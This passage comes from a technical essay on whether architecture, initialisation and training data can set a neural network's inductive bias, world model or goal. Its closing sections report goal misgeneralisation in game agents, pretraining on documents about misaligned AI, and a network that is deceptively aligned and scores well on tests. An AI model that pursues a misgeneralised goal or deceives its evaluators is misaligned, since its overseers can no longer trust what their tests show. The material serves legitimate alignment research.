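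A network that can express every seven-input function gives each of them some positive probability, so there is a limit to how many more bits one such network can lose than another. But this limit can be nearly as large as the 128 bits needed to list all of a function's labels. A function with a probability of 1.1 per cent takes about 6.5 bits to specify, while a learner that treats all functions alike needs 128 bits, about 120 more. A guarantee that one learner loses at most 120 bits more than another is nearly worthless here, since tossing a coin for every label loses only 128.

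Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, try to restore a useful guarantee for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels Y for some inputs X that the receiver already has. The sender first describes a network h and then the labels, using the network's predictions to shorten them. The total length is

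−log2 α(h) − log2 p(Y given X and h),

where α is a prior over the network's weights. The designer can choose any α, and each choice amounts to a description language for networks. A poor choice makes some regularities expensive to express, so the shortest message may miss them.

Shaw and colleagues construct a transformer that works as an interpreter. Some of its weights emulate a universal Turing machine, and learnable symbols placed before the input encode a program z. The prior gives this setting of the weights a probability of 2^−|z|, so describing the network takes as many bits as the program contains. Adding layers lets the transformer run longer computations, and increasing its maximum input length gives it more memory. As both grow without limit, the length of the shortest message comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve, whatever the data.

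The constant still depends on which Turing machine is chosen, so the original freedom remains in that choice. Shaw and colleagues also point out that real networks and datasets are finite, and that emulating a Turing machine wastes a transformer's ability to compute many things in parallel. The guarantee covers only the network with the shortest message, and training still has to find it.

They tested this last point with a more practical prior, a mixture of bell curves over the weights that adapts during training. For one algorithmic task, they built a simple solution by hand. This network scored well on the training objective and generalised well, but standard training from random weights failed to find it. As with the search for the smallest circuit, even a designer who specifies a good preference gets whatever solution the optimiser easily reaches.

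### Weakening the preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that they could weaken the preference for simple functions in some networks by spreading the random starting weights more widely. The effect depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, widely spread starting weights make tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which physicists call a chaotic regime, and the preference is weaker. Spreading the weights barely changes the preference in networks that use ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged.

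The tests again used seven inputs, but with ten layers of 40 units. The spread of the starting weights, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8. The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. On simple target functions, networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

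Mingard and colleagues estimate that the σ_w = 8 network still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. This was nearly the case for the σ_w = 1 network.

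Suppose instead that the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2). A 20-bit function is then a million times as probable as a 60-bit one. But there are about a trillion times as many 60-bit functions, so together they are a million times as probable as all the 20-bit functions. A learner can therefore give every simple function a higher probability than any complex one and still usually end up with a complex one.

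Mingard and colleagues also checked whether this prior explains what training finds. They multiplied the total probability at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit a random training set. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses only a few examples at each step. In this small system, gradient descent did resemble Bayesian updating, a question that *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* left open.

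An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), includes tests on images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also generalised worse as σ_w increased, and worse still with more layers. The researchers could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction for these larger problems, so they rely on the resemblance to the seven-input results. They could weaken the preference for simplicity by changing the starting weights, but report that they could not make it much stronger than it normally is.

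### Whether the optimiser matters

If random weights already favour simple functions, the optimiser may contribute little to a trained network's preference for them. The volume hypothesis holds that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, and that SGD succeeds because it is likely to land on one of them. One experiment drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples. The resulting networks did worse than those trained by SGD, which seemed to refute the hypothesis. Another experiment, with much more data, supported it.

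Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of settings is finite. Even the smallest network had 75,958 weights, too many to check every setting, so they estimated what share of settings produces each combination of training and test accuracy. They did this with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination makes further visits to it less likely, until the walk spends about equal time on every combination. Combinations produced by more settings need a larger correction to reach that balance, so the size of the correction shows how common each one is.

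This method let them estimate the test accuracy of a typical setting of the weights that fits all the training data, and compare it with that of a network trained by gradient descent. They tested three architectures on two sets of images, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data increased, and the architecture accounted for more of the result. These are small networks with unusual weights, so the finding explains the earlier conflict better than it predicts the behaviour of a large language model.

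Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that an optimiser need not contribute anything in principle. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, and choose its weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can produce the true labels, the chance of an error on a new input is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

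w × d × W × D / n.

The proof works by counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. When a few units compute the function, many of the other weights can vary without much effect, so one small solution corresponds to a vast number of large ones. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network would have probability zero, so the proof must show that the small network still works when all its weights shift slightly.

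If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 10 and d is 3, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest explanation, although it also rises as the large network gets wider. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some false labels. Nobody could run this random selection on a realistic network, so the theorem shows what architecture alone can do but doesn't show that SGD works the same way.

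"Simple" in this theorem means "computable by a small ReLU network". A function that needs few ReLU units may need many units of another kind, so a designer who changes the units also changes which functions count as simple.

### How training erases a designer's setting

Mingard and his co-workers controlled the preference for simplicity through the starting weights, but a designer also needs that control to last through training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier from starting weights at 25 scales, with ten random starts at each scale, and measured how much the final test accuracy depended on the scale.

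| Training method | Spread in test accuracy across starting scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, small steps | 26.5 points |
| AdamW, small steps | 4.7 points |
| Adam, small steps | 4.3 points |
| Muon, small steps | 4.0 points |
| SGD, larger steps and a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| SGD, well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 points |

All these figures are for batches of 128 images. With small SGD steps, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, even though every version fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. Adam, AdamW and Muon, which adapt their steps during training, removed most of the gap, as did larger steps combined with a penalty on large weights. The standard recipe also reached the highest accuracy, 94.2 per cent.

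Das and colleagues explain this by tracking forgetting with a different quantity in each case. For plain SGD, the quantity is the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. For a penalty on large weights, it is the strength of the penalty times the sum of the step sizes. Over the same number of steps, making each step ten times larger multiplies the first quantity by a hundred and the second by ten. Under plain SGD, more passes with tiny steps cause little forgetting because the squared step sizes add up slowly.

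The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not directly show how the complexity of the functions changed. These classifiers also rescale their internal signals, which cancels much of the effect larger weights would have on the function. A large starting scale may therefore have reduced accuracy mainly by making each training step smaller relative to the weights. Either way, if a designer tried to set the effective prior through the starting scale, a good modern training recipe would undo that choice. The architecture stays in place throughout training, so its influence remains even when the effect of the starting scale is lost.

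### Changing the activation function

Activation functions are part of the architecture, so training does not normally change them. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, a July 2026 preprint, Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned them from data. They replaced a standard transformer's activation function, and the function it uses to weigh different parts of its input, with flexible curves made of straight segments. They first adjusted the curves on data that was not used to train the weights. Several networks with different random starts shared the same curves, so that the curves would not fit the quirks of one network. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

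On small algorithmic tasks, the new curves let networks learn four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster, and on some tasks they removed most of the variation between random starts. When networks had to copy sequences longer than any used to train their weights, standard transformers failed completely, a known modification helped, and learned curves improved on the modification. The curves were learned using somewhat longer sequences than the weights were, but the test sequences were longer still.

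However, a curve that helped with one algorithmic task rarely helped with another unless the two were closely related, such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many curves made other tasks harder than with a standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better between datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is rarely the best even among similar designs, and that specialised designs are less general.

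This gives a designer finer control than the spread of the starting weights does, but it works through examples. The researchers supplied addition problems and searched for curves that made addition easy to learn, rather than specifying directly that a network should prefer addition. A designer can use the method to favour a family of functions they can already illustrate, but it gives no way to predict from a curve's shape which other functions will become easier to learn.

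In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted OpenAI's CLIP models, which are larger networks that match images with text. In one set of models, they replaced the ReLU activation function with smoother versions. They measured simplicity with a ratio that compares how strongly a model's output responds to coarse features of an image and to fine detail. As the activation function became smoother, the ratio for one model rose from 1.59 to 2.42, which they read as a stronger preference for simplicity. An older measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout.

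Whether a designer has strengthened the preference for simplicity can therefore depend on the measure used. The best strength also depends on the task. Chang and colleagues found that models with a stronger preference for simplicity did better on images unlike those in training, while more complex models better resisted images altered by an attacker with access to the model.

### When the simple function is the wrong one

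What is simple for a network can be very different from what is simple under a universal prior, and parity is an example. The input is a string of d bits, half of which are relevant. The label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner has to work out which bits are relevant, but looking at only some of the relevant bits gives no information about the label. Parity has a very short program, which needs little more than a list of the relevant bits. For d = 20 there are 184,756 possible lists, and about 30 examples would almost certainly be enough to rule out all but one. Yet broad classes of learning methods provably need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, and long parities are also hard for networks trained by gradient descent to learn.

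*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with plain layered networks on parities, varying the length of each parity and how often the label matches it. The transformers coped better with unreliable labels but struggled to learn long parities, even when these predicted the label well and data were plentiful. Noise hurt the plain networks more, but they kept improving on long parities as the data increased. Paren attributes the difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used different step sizes and penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

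In one of his experiments, a transformer with twice the width, 30 times the data and twice the training steps did worse than the smaller version, contrary to the usual expectation that scale helps. The smaller one saw each example about 320 times, and the larger one only about 21 times. With so much fresh data, the larger network did not fit even its training set within the allotted steps. The obstacle was the speed of learning, which no measure of a function's description length takes into account.

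*Trapped by simplicity*, a February 2026 preprint on noisy inputs, reports that transformers beat LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, when the label was a parity or a majority vote of a few bits. On Boolean functions more generally, transformers failed to recover the true function from noisy inputs. Controlled experiments with altered training objectives linked this failure to the transformers' preference for simple functions.

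Noise can make that preference harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true rule outputs 1 only when all seven inputs are 1. The true rule is then more accurate than "always 0" by 1/128, or about 0.8 percentage points. If noise flips each recorded bit one time in twenty, a record of seven 1s is correct only about 70 per cent of the time, and the gain falls to 0.3 points. A learner with a strong preference for simple functions may learn "always 0" instead.

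More data can reverse a network's initial preference for one function over another. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the labels encoded using it.

One test of the idea used coloured handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour gave an easy but unreliable clue, and a small watermark gave a more complicated one that depended on where the image came from. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when data are scarce, shape with more data, and watermarks with more still, and the trained networks did. The preference for simplicity at first kept them from using shape, which was the right rule, and later kept them from using the misleading watermarks. A designer who wants the shape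 rule therefore needs enough data for the network to stop relying on colour, but not so much that it starts relying on watermarks.

### How fine the controls are

A rough count shows why settings of this kind cannot single out an arbitrary function. Suppose a designer can choose among a million training recipes, each with its own architecture, activation function, optimiser and other settings. Each recipe has one effective prior, which can give more than half its weight to only one function. The recipes can therefore favour at most a million of the 3.4 × 10^38 Boolean functions of seven inputs. If a probability of one in a thousand is enough, each prior can favour up to a thousand functions, but the total is still at most a billion.

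Müller's U_bad escapes this limit because its description contains the million coin tosses it favours. A network's designer can similarly put information about the desired function into the network. Shaw and his co-workers put it into the weights of their hand-built solution, which they could do only because they already knew the solution. Teney and his co-workers supplied it through the examples from which their curves were learned.

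A designer can also favour a property that many functions share, which is more specific than adjusting a general preference but less specific than naming one function. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained a transformer to distinguish two kinds of particle jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. A penalty discouraged its output from changing when the same jet was described from the point of view of a moving observer. Accuracy on familiar jets was 94.0 per cent with the penalty and 94.2 without it. On jets from a particle absent from training, the penalty raised a score from 0.42 to 0.53, where guessing gets 0.5. The designer had chosen the symmetry correctly, and the penalty moved the network towards functions that respect it, but those functions were still little better than guessing on the unfamiliar particle.

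## Whether architecture and training data can select a world model or a goal

Glowacki's penalty favoured every function with a certain symmetry, but a designer who wants a network to learn one particular world model is aiming at a much narrower target. Planetary motion is a good test because two models predict the same orbits. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also apply beyond orbits. A network that predicts orbits well could be using either model, or neither.

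### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, infer a network's world model from how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. Their inductive bias probe starts with a world model the network might have learned, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune (further train) a copy of the network on a few labelled lists of moves and record its guesses for other lists. Then they start again with new labels.

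If the network generalises by board, it should make the same guess in every trial for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often make different guesses for lists that lead to different boards. The probe scores these two behaviours separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network. Both scores are needed because a network that always makes the same guess would score 1 on the first.

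For the planets, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). In Newton's model, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, with 100 examples each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

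In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force for planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. The known points contained enough information, because a simple method that looked up the two most similar known states made accurate predictions.

They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended only on the mass of one body, not on distance. When the researchers repeated the search with a predictor that had access to the true state, they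 found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a patchwork of rules for particular cases.

### The same data in five architectures

A simpler experiment shows how much architecture matters. An agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions, and the network is given only the list of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained five architectures on such lists, then applied the probe to them and, for comparison, to networks with random weights.

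| Architecture | Same position, same guess: random weights | Same position, same guess: trained | Different position, different guess: random weights | Different position, different guess: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

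All five architectures always predicted a legal next move, so their predictions alone would not have revealed these differences. The transformer did worst on both scores after training. The other four process a sequence step by step and carry a running summary forward, which may suit them to this task because the agent's position is a running summary of its moves.

In Othello, training did not improve the transformer's bias towards the true board. Its score for treating the same board alike stayed at about 0.70, and its score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet about 90 per cent of its top choices were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted board often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the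 true one.

Training on the next move therefore favoured a coarser world model that was enough to choose a legal move. More games of the same kind would not necessarily correct this, because a network given the full list of moves so far can work out the legal next moves from scratch at each turn. A designer who wanted the network to model the full board would have to train it on a task that requires the full board.

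### Whether fine-tuning hides the world model

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning alters the network that the probe is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged. They fitted a single linear formula to predict the force from the activity of the network's units, then tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

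| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula applied to the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear formula applied to the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The network had encoded a good deal of information about force, and full fine-tuning destroyed much of it. Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the deeper layers, which lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. When the data vary so little, a network can reduce its error by using shortcuts that fail on other data.

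Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a supernova simulation, the original networks predicted poorly, and a linear formula applied to one of them had an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent because the network learned the answer during the test.

These results show that information about force was present, but they don't show an inductive bias towards Newton's laws. The linear formula finds force because the researchers trained it on examples of force. A network could encode force alongside many other quantities and still rely on the others when it learns a new task. Uniform star masses are also unlikely to be the full explanation, because the networks that yielded five wrong formulas had been fine-tuned on systems with stars from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass.

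The objection does matter in practice, because even if a designer gets the right world model into a network, later training may not use it and may erase it. The same pretrained network extrapolated much better with fine-tuning of only its last layer than with fine-tuning of all its layers. Its effective prior for a new task therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on what it has already learned.

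### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made three changes to how the network handles space and time to see whether they could make it learn Newton's model.

The first change concerned how the network represented space. The earlier transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, which together covered 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, so each was about two million kilometres wide. Each bin started with its own random set of numbers inside the network, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear formula for recovering positions from these numbers in the published network had an R² of only 0.86 and turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds.

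They studied the problem in a simpler setting, with objects that swing back and forth along a line. If V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data, the quality of the network's map roughly followed

1 − R² = 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The researchers avoided this problem by using continuous numbers for both the network's input coordinates and its predictions.

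Continuous predictions also let small errors build up, because each forecast becomes part of the input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Bins limit this by forcing each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. The second change was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training while still requiring the correct next position, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

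These two changes led to Kepler's model. The network had access to up to 100 earlier positions, enough to fit an ellipse and continue along it. The third change was to shorten this window to two positions. A standard approximation shows why this matters. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, a is its acceleration and Δt is the time between observations, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a × Δt².

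The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions can easily compute the straight line, and then has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in the experiment's units, with Δt = 0.2, the straight line misses the next position by 0.04.

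Liu and colleagues told the two models apart by fitting linear formulas to the activity inside each network. One group predicted the size and direction of the force, and the other predicted the ellipse's length, width and orientation. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Positions available to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

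Both networks learned from the same kind of orbits, so the longer window made a difference because the architecture changed the effective prior, not because the data contained more evidence for one model. This is the clearest case here of a designer selecting one world model over another that fits the same observations.

Each network still encoded the other model's quantities fairly well, so the selection was only partial. The shorter window reduced the unexplained variation in force from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It worked partly by making the rival model harder to use, because it is hard to fit an ellipse to two noisy positions.

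The designers also had to know part of the answer. They chose a window of two because Newton's equation of motion involves acceleration, and two successive positions are enough to predict the next if the force is known. They did not have to know that the force weakens with the square of the distance. But if they had chosen the window by predictive accuracy, they would have kept Kepler's model, because the longer window gave smaller errors over many steps.

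The experiment was simpler than the one it was meant to correct. Each system had a single planet and the sun's pull was always the same, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes from linear formulas, which can show what a network encodes but not how it would generalise to a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's model would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Fine-tuning would leave the short window in place but might still damage the network's representation of force, as it did in Internò and colleagues' experiment.

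### Distilling a prior into starting weights

If a designer can write down a prior but doesn't know which architecture would produce it, they can try to teach it to a network through examples. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

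They began with a small set of operations for building such rules, including repetition and joining strings. Their prior gave higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. They then drew languages at random from this prior and used them to train an LSTM by meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. They used the copy's test errors to adjust the original so that the next copy would learn the language more easily. This process produced a set of starting weights.

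The researchers tested these weights on 56 languages kept out of the meta-learning. A standard network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as an exact Bayesian learner to reach the same score. The network with the new starting weights needed about as many as the Bayesian learner. That network took at most two and a half minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

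They then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between at each step. The new starting weights lowered it only from 19.75 to 19.67. The effect was larger for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, whose perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2.

The grammar improvements were also concentrated where one would expect from the prior. The network usually did better on nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room", which resemble the repetition rule. In one set of grammar tests, removing the questions about such phrases left the two networks almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.2 per cent correct. Since the networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same English text, the different starting weights must have changed the effective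 prior, and some of that change survived training on millions of words.

It is less clear that the network acquired the prior the researchers had written down. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested this by reversing the preference for simplicity. They wrote 5,000 languages with grammar lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 bits. They trained some networks mainly on languages with short grammars and others mainly on languages with longer ones. If meta-learning transfers the prior, the second group should have learned new languages less well, but the two groups performed about the same.

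Meta-learning on just one suitable language helped about as much as meta-learning on all 5,000. In one such language, each string is a run of As followed by equally long runs of Bs and Cs. The researchers changed which symbols played these roles from one round to the next, so the network could not just memorise the strings. If the network had copied the distribution of its practice languages, it should have put all its prior probability on that one language and failed on any other.

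Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-learning gives the network useful mechanisms it can reuse, such as a way to count. Practice on languages that do not require such mechanisms helped little. Meta-learning also did not help GRUs, a similar kind of network that cannot learn to count in this way. The researchers did not look inside the networks for counters, so they inferred this explanation from where meta-learning helped and where it did not.

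A mechanism such as a counter also changes what a network learns easily, so it is a kind of inductive bias. But a designer who writes down a prior over languages expects to control how probable each language is. If the network learns only a counter from the practice languages, two very different priors can have the same effect, and the designer has much less control than expected.

### Whether the distilled prior lasts

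*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) further objects that a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas starting weights affect where learning begins and later training only fits the network to the data. The original experiment trained the network on each new language for 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues extended training on small sets of examples to more than 40 passes, the network began to overfit in all 56 languages, and its performance on new strings deteriorated.

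A short training period could be seen as part of the prior, because the network can only reach solutions close to its starting weights, so the designer favours those solutions. Well and colleagues accept that this interpretation is possible, but they see no reason why those solutions should match the written prior or why a fixed number of passes should give the right balance.

They also question how the original experiment measured success. The score covered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which appeared in the training data. For the language in which a number of As is followed by the same number of Bs, a network trained on 1,000 strings got a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it could handle any number.

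In this language, a string with more than 38 As occurs only about once in five million, so the failure would rarely matter for ordinary prediction. But the network was also somewhat worse on typical strings, with an average loss of 0.306 per symbol against a best possible 0.273. The rare strings matter to a designer who wants a particular world model because they show whether the network has learned the rule or only something that resembles it on common cases.

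A bias that exists only in a network's starting weights lasts only if later training preserves it. The English results show that a distilled bias can survive much training, but the longer runs on formal languages show that it may not keep a network on the right solution. Das and his co-workers found a similar weakness in an image classifier, where a standard training recipe removed the influence of the starting weights' scale.

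### Training on random programs

Meta-learning can also target the universal prior itself. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an early attempt that trained networks on sequences produced by universal Turing machines. The aim was for a network to approximate Solomonoff induction as it reads a sequence, without further changes to its weights.

The emerald example shows how the choice of machine affects a network's predictions. Suppose a designer generates training sequences by running random programs in Basic, and keeps only those that fit hypothesis A or B. For every sequence in which the stones turn blue on day 10, there are 128 in which they stay green. After nine green stones, the forecast with the lowest average loss gives green a probability of 128/129, or 99.2 per cent. If the sequences come from Extended instead, only one in nine stays green, and the best forecast for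 green is 11.1 per cent. A network that fits its training data well will therefore reproduce the prior of the language that generated the data.

Training a network on random programs is the most direct way to turn a description language into the network's prior. A designer could use Müller's machine U_bad, in which case more than half the training sequences would be the same million coin tosses. Whether this method changes the prior or provides more information through the data depends on the stage of training, because the random programs are data while the network's weights are changing and become its prior for any new sequence once training ends.

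In practice, a designer has to limit the programs' length and running time, and the network reproduces the resulting prior only approximately. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how far the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for networks with limited capacity and imperfect training. These approximation errors also matter for a deliberately chosen prior, because the network might approximate badly the hypotheses the designer cares about.

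In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) enriches random data by passing it through random computations, and shows theoretically that the result approaches the universal prior in the limit. The method prepares a network before anyone knows its task, so it is meant to give a broad advantage rather than to favour one world model.

In the more recent *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two networks together from random weights. A generator proposes programs for a universal Turing machine, and a learner predicts their output. Neither network trains on natural data, so any success on such data would have to come from patterns in the programs. The designer still chooses the machine but has less direct control over the distribution of programs than in earlier work, because the generator determines which programs the learner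 encounters.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that networks first trained on the output of simple algorithms kept some of the benefits of that training after fine-tuning on other tasks. Different algorithms improved different skills, and transferring only certain layers sometimes worked better than transferring all of them. What the networks retain looks more like the reusable mechanisms that Goodale and colleagues describe than a prior that assigns a chosen probability to each hypothesis.

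### From game levels to learned goals

Experiments on goals have to separate what an agent can do from what it is trying to do. Langosco and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple platform game. They trained agents to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and continued to the end. The agents could still avoid obstacles, but they no longer did what the researchers had rewarded. This is known as goal misgeneralisation.

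"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in training, so which one the agents learned depended on their inductive bias. The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels, but this gives the agent evidence against the wrong goal without changing its prior. To show that a designer can change the prior over goals, an experiment has to keep the ambiguous levels the same and change something else.

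Developers can change the text a language model learns from before it is trained to be an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. The differences shrank but did not disappear during post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

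A fall from 45 to 9 per cent reduces the odds of a misaligned response by a factor of about eight, or three bits. We cannot compare these with the bits in Hubinger's argument about deceptive networks, which measure the relative probability of different networks rather than how models respond to test questions. A deceptively aligned network could also score well on such questions.

The added documents contain direct information about how an AI system might behave, so during pretraining they provided more evidence. Their influence on post-training is closer to that of a prior. If two models go through identical post-training and still behave differently, the difference must come from what they learned before it. The gap also narrowed, which suggests that post-training supplied further evidence, much as repeated observations reduce the initial advantage in bits that a prior gives a hypothesis.

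It is harder to say whether the documents changed the models' goals. Tice and colleagues propose that models absorb expectations about how AI systems behave, then act accordingly when they take that role. On that account, the documents first change part of the world model. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior likewise changed what AIXI expected, which looked to an observer like a new goal. One could distinguish an expectation from a goal by giving the model good evidence that AI systems of its kind behave differently, because an expectation should change in response and a goal need not.

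A more direct test would combine the two experiments. Researchers could pretrain two copies of a model on text that differs only in whether it describes game-playing agents as wanting coins or wanting to reach the exit. They would then train both copies on the same levels, with the coin always at the exit, and test them with the coin elsewhere. If one copy went for the coin and the other for the exit, the text would have acted as a prior over goals, because the levels gave both copies the same evidence. Further training with the coin away from the exit would show how long the difference lasts.
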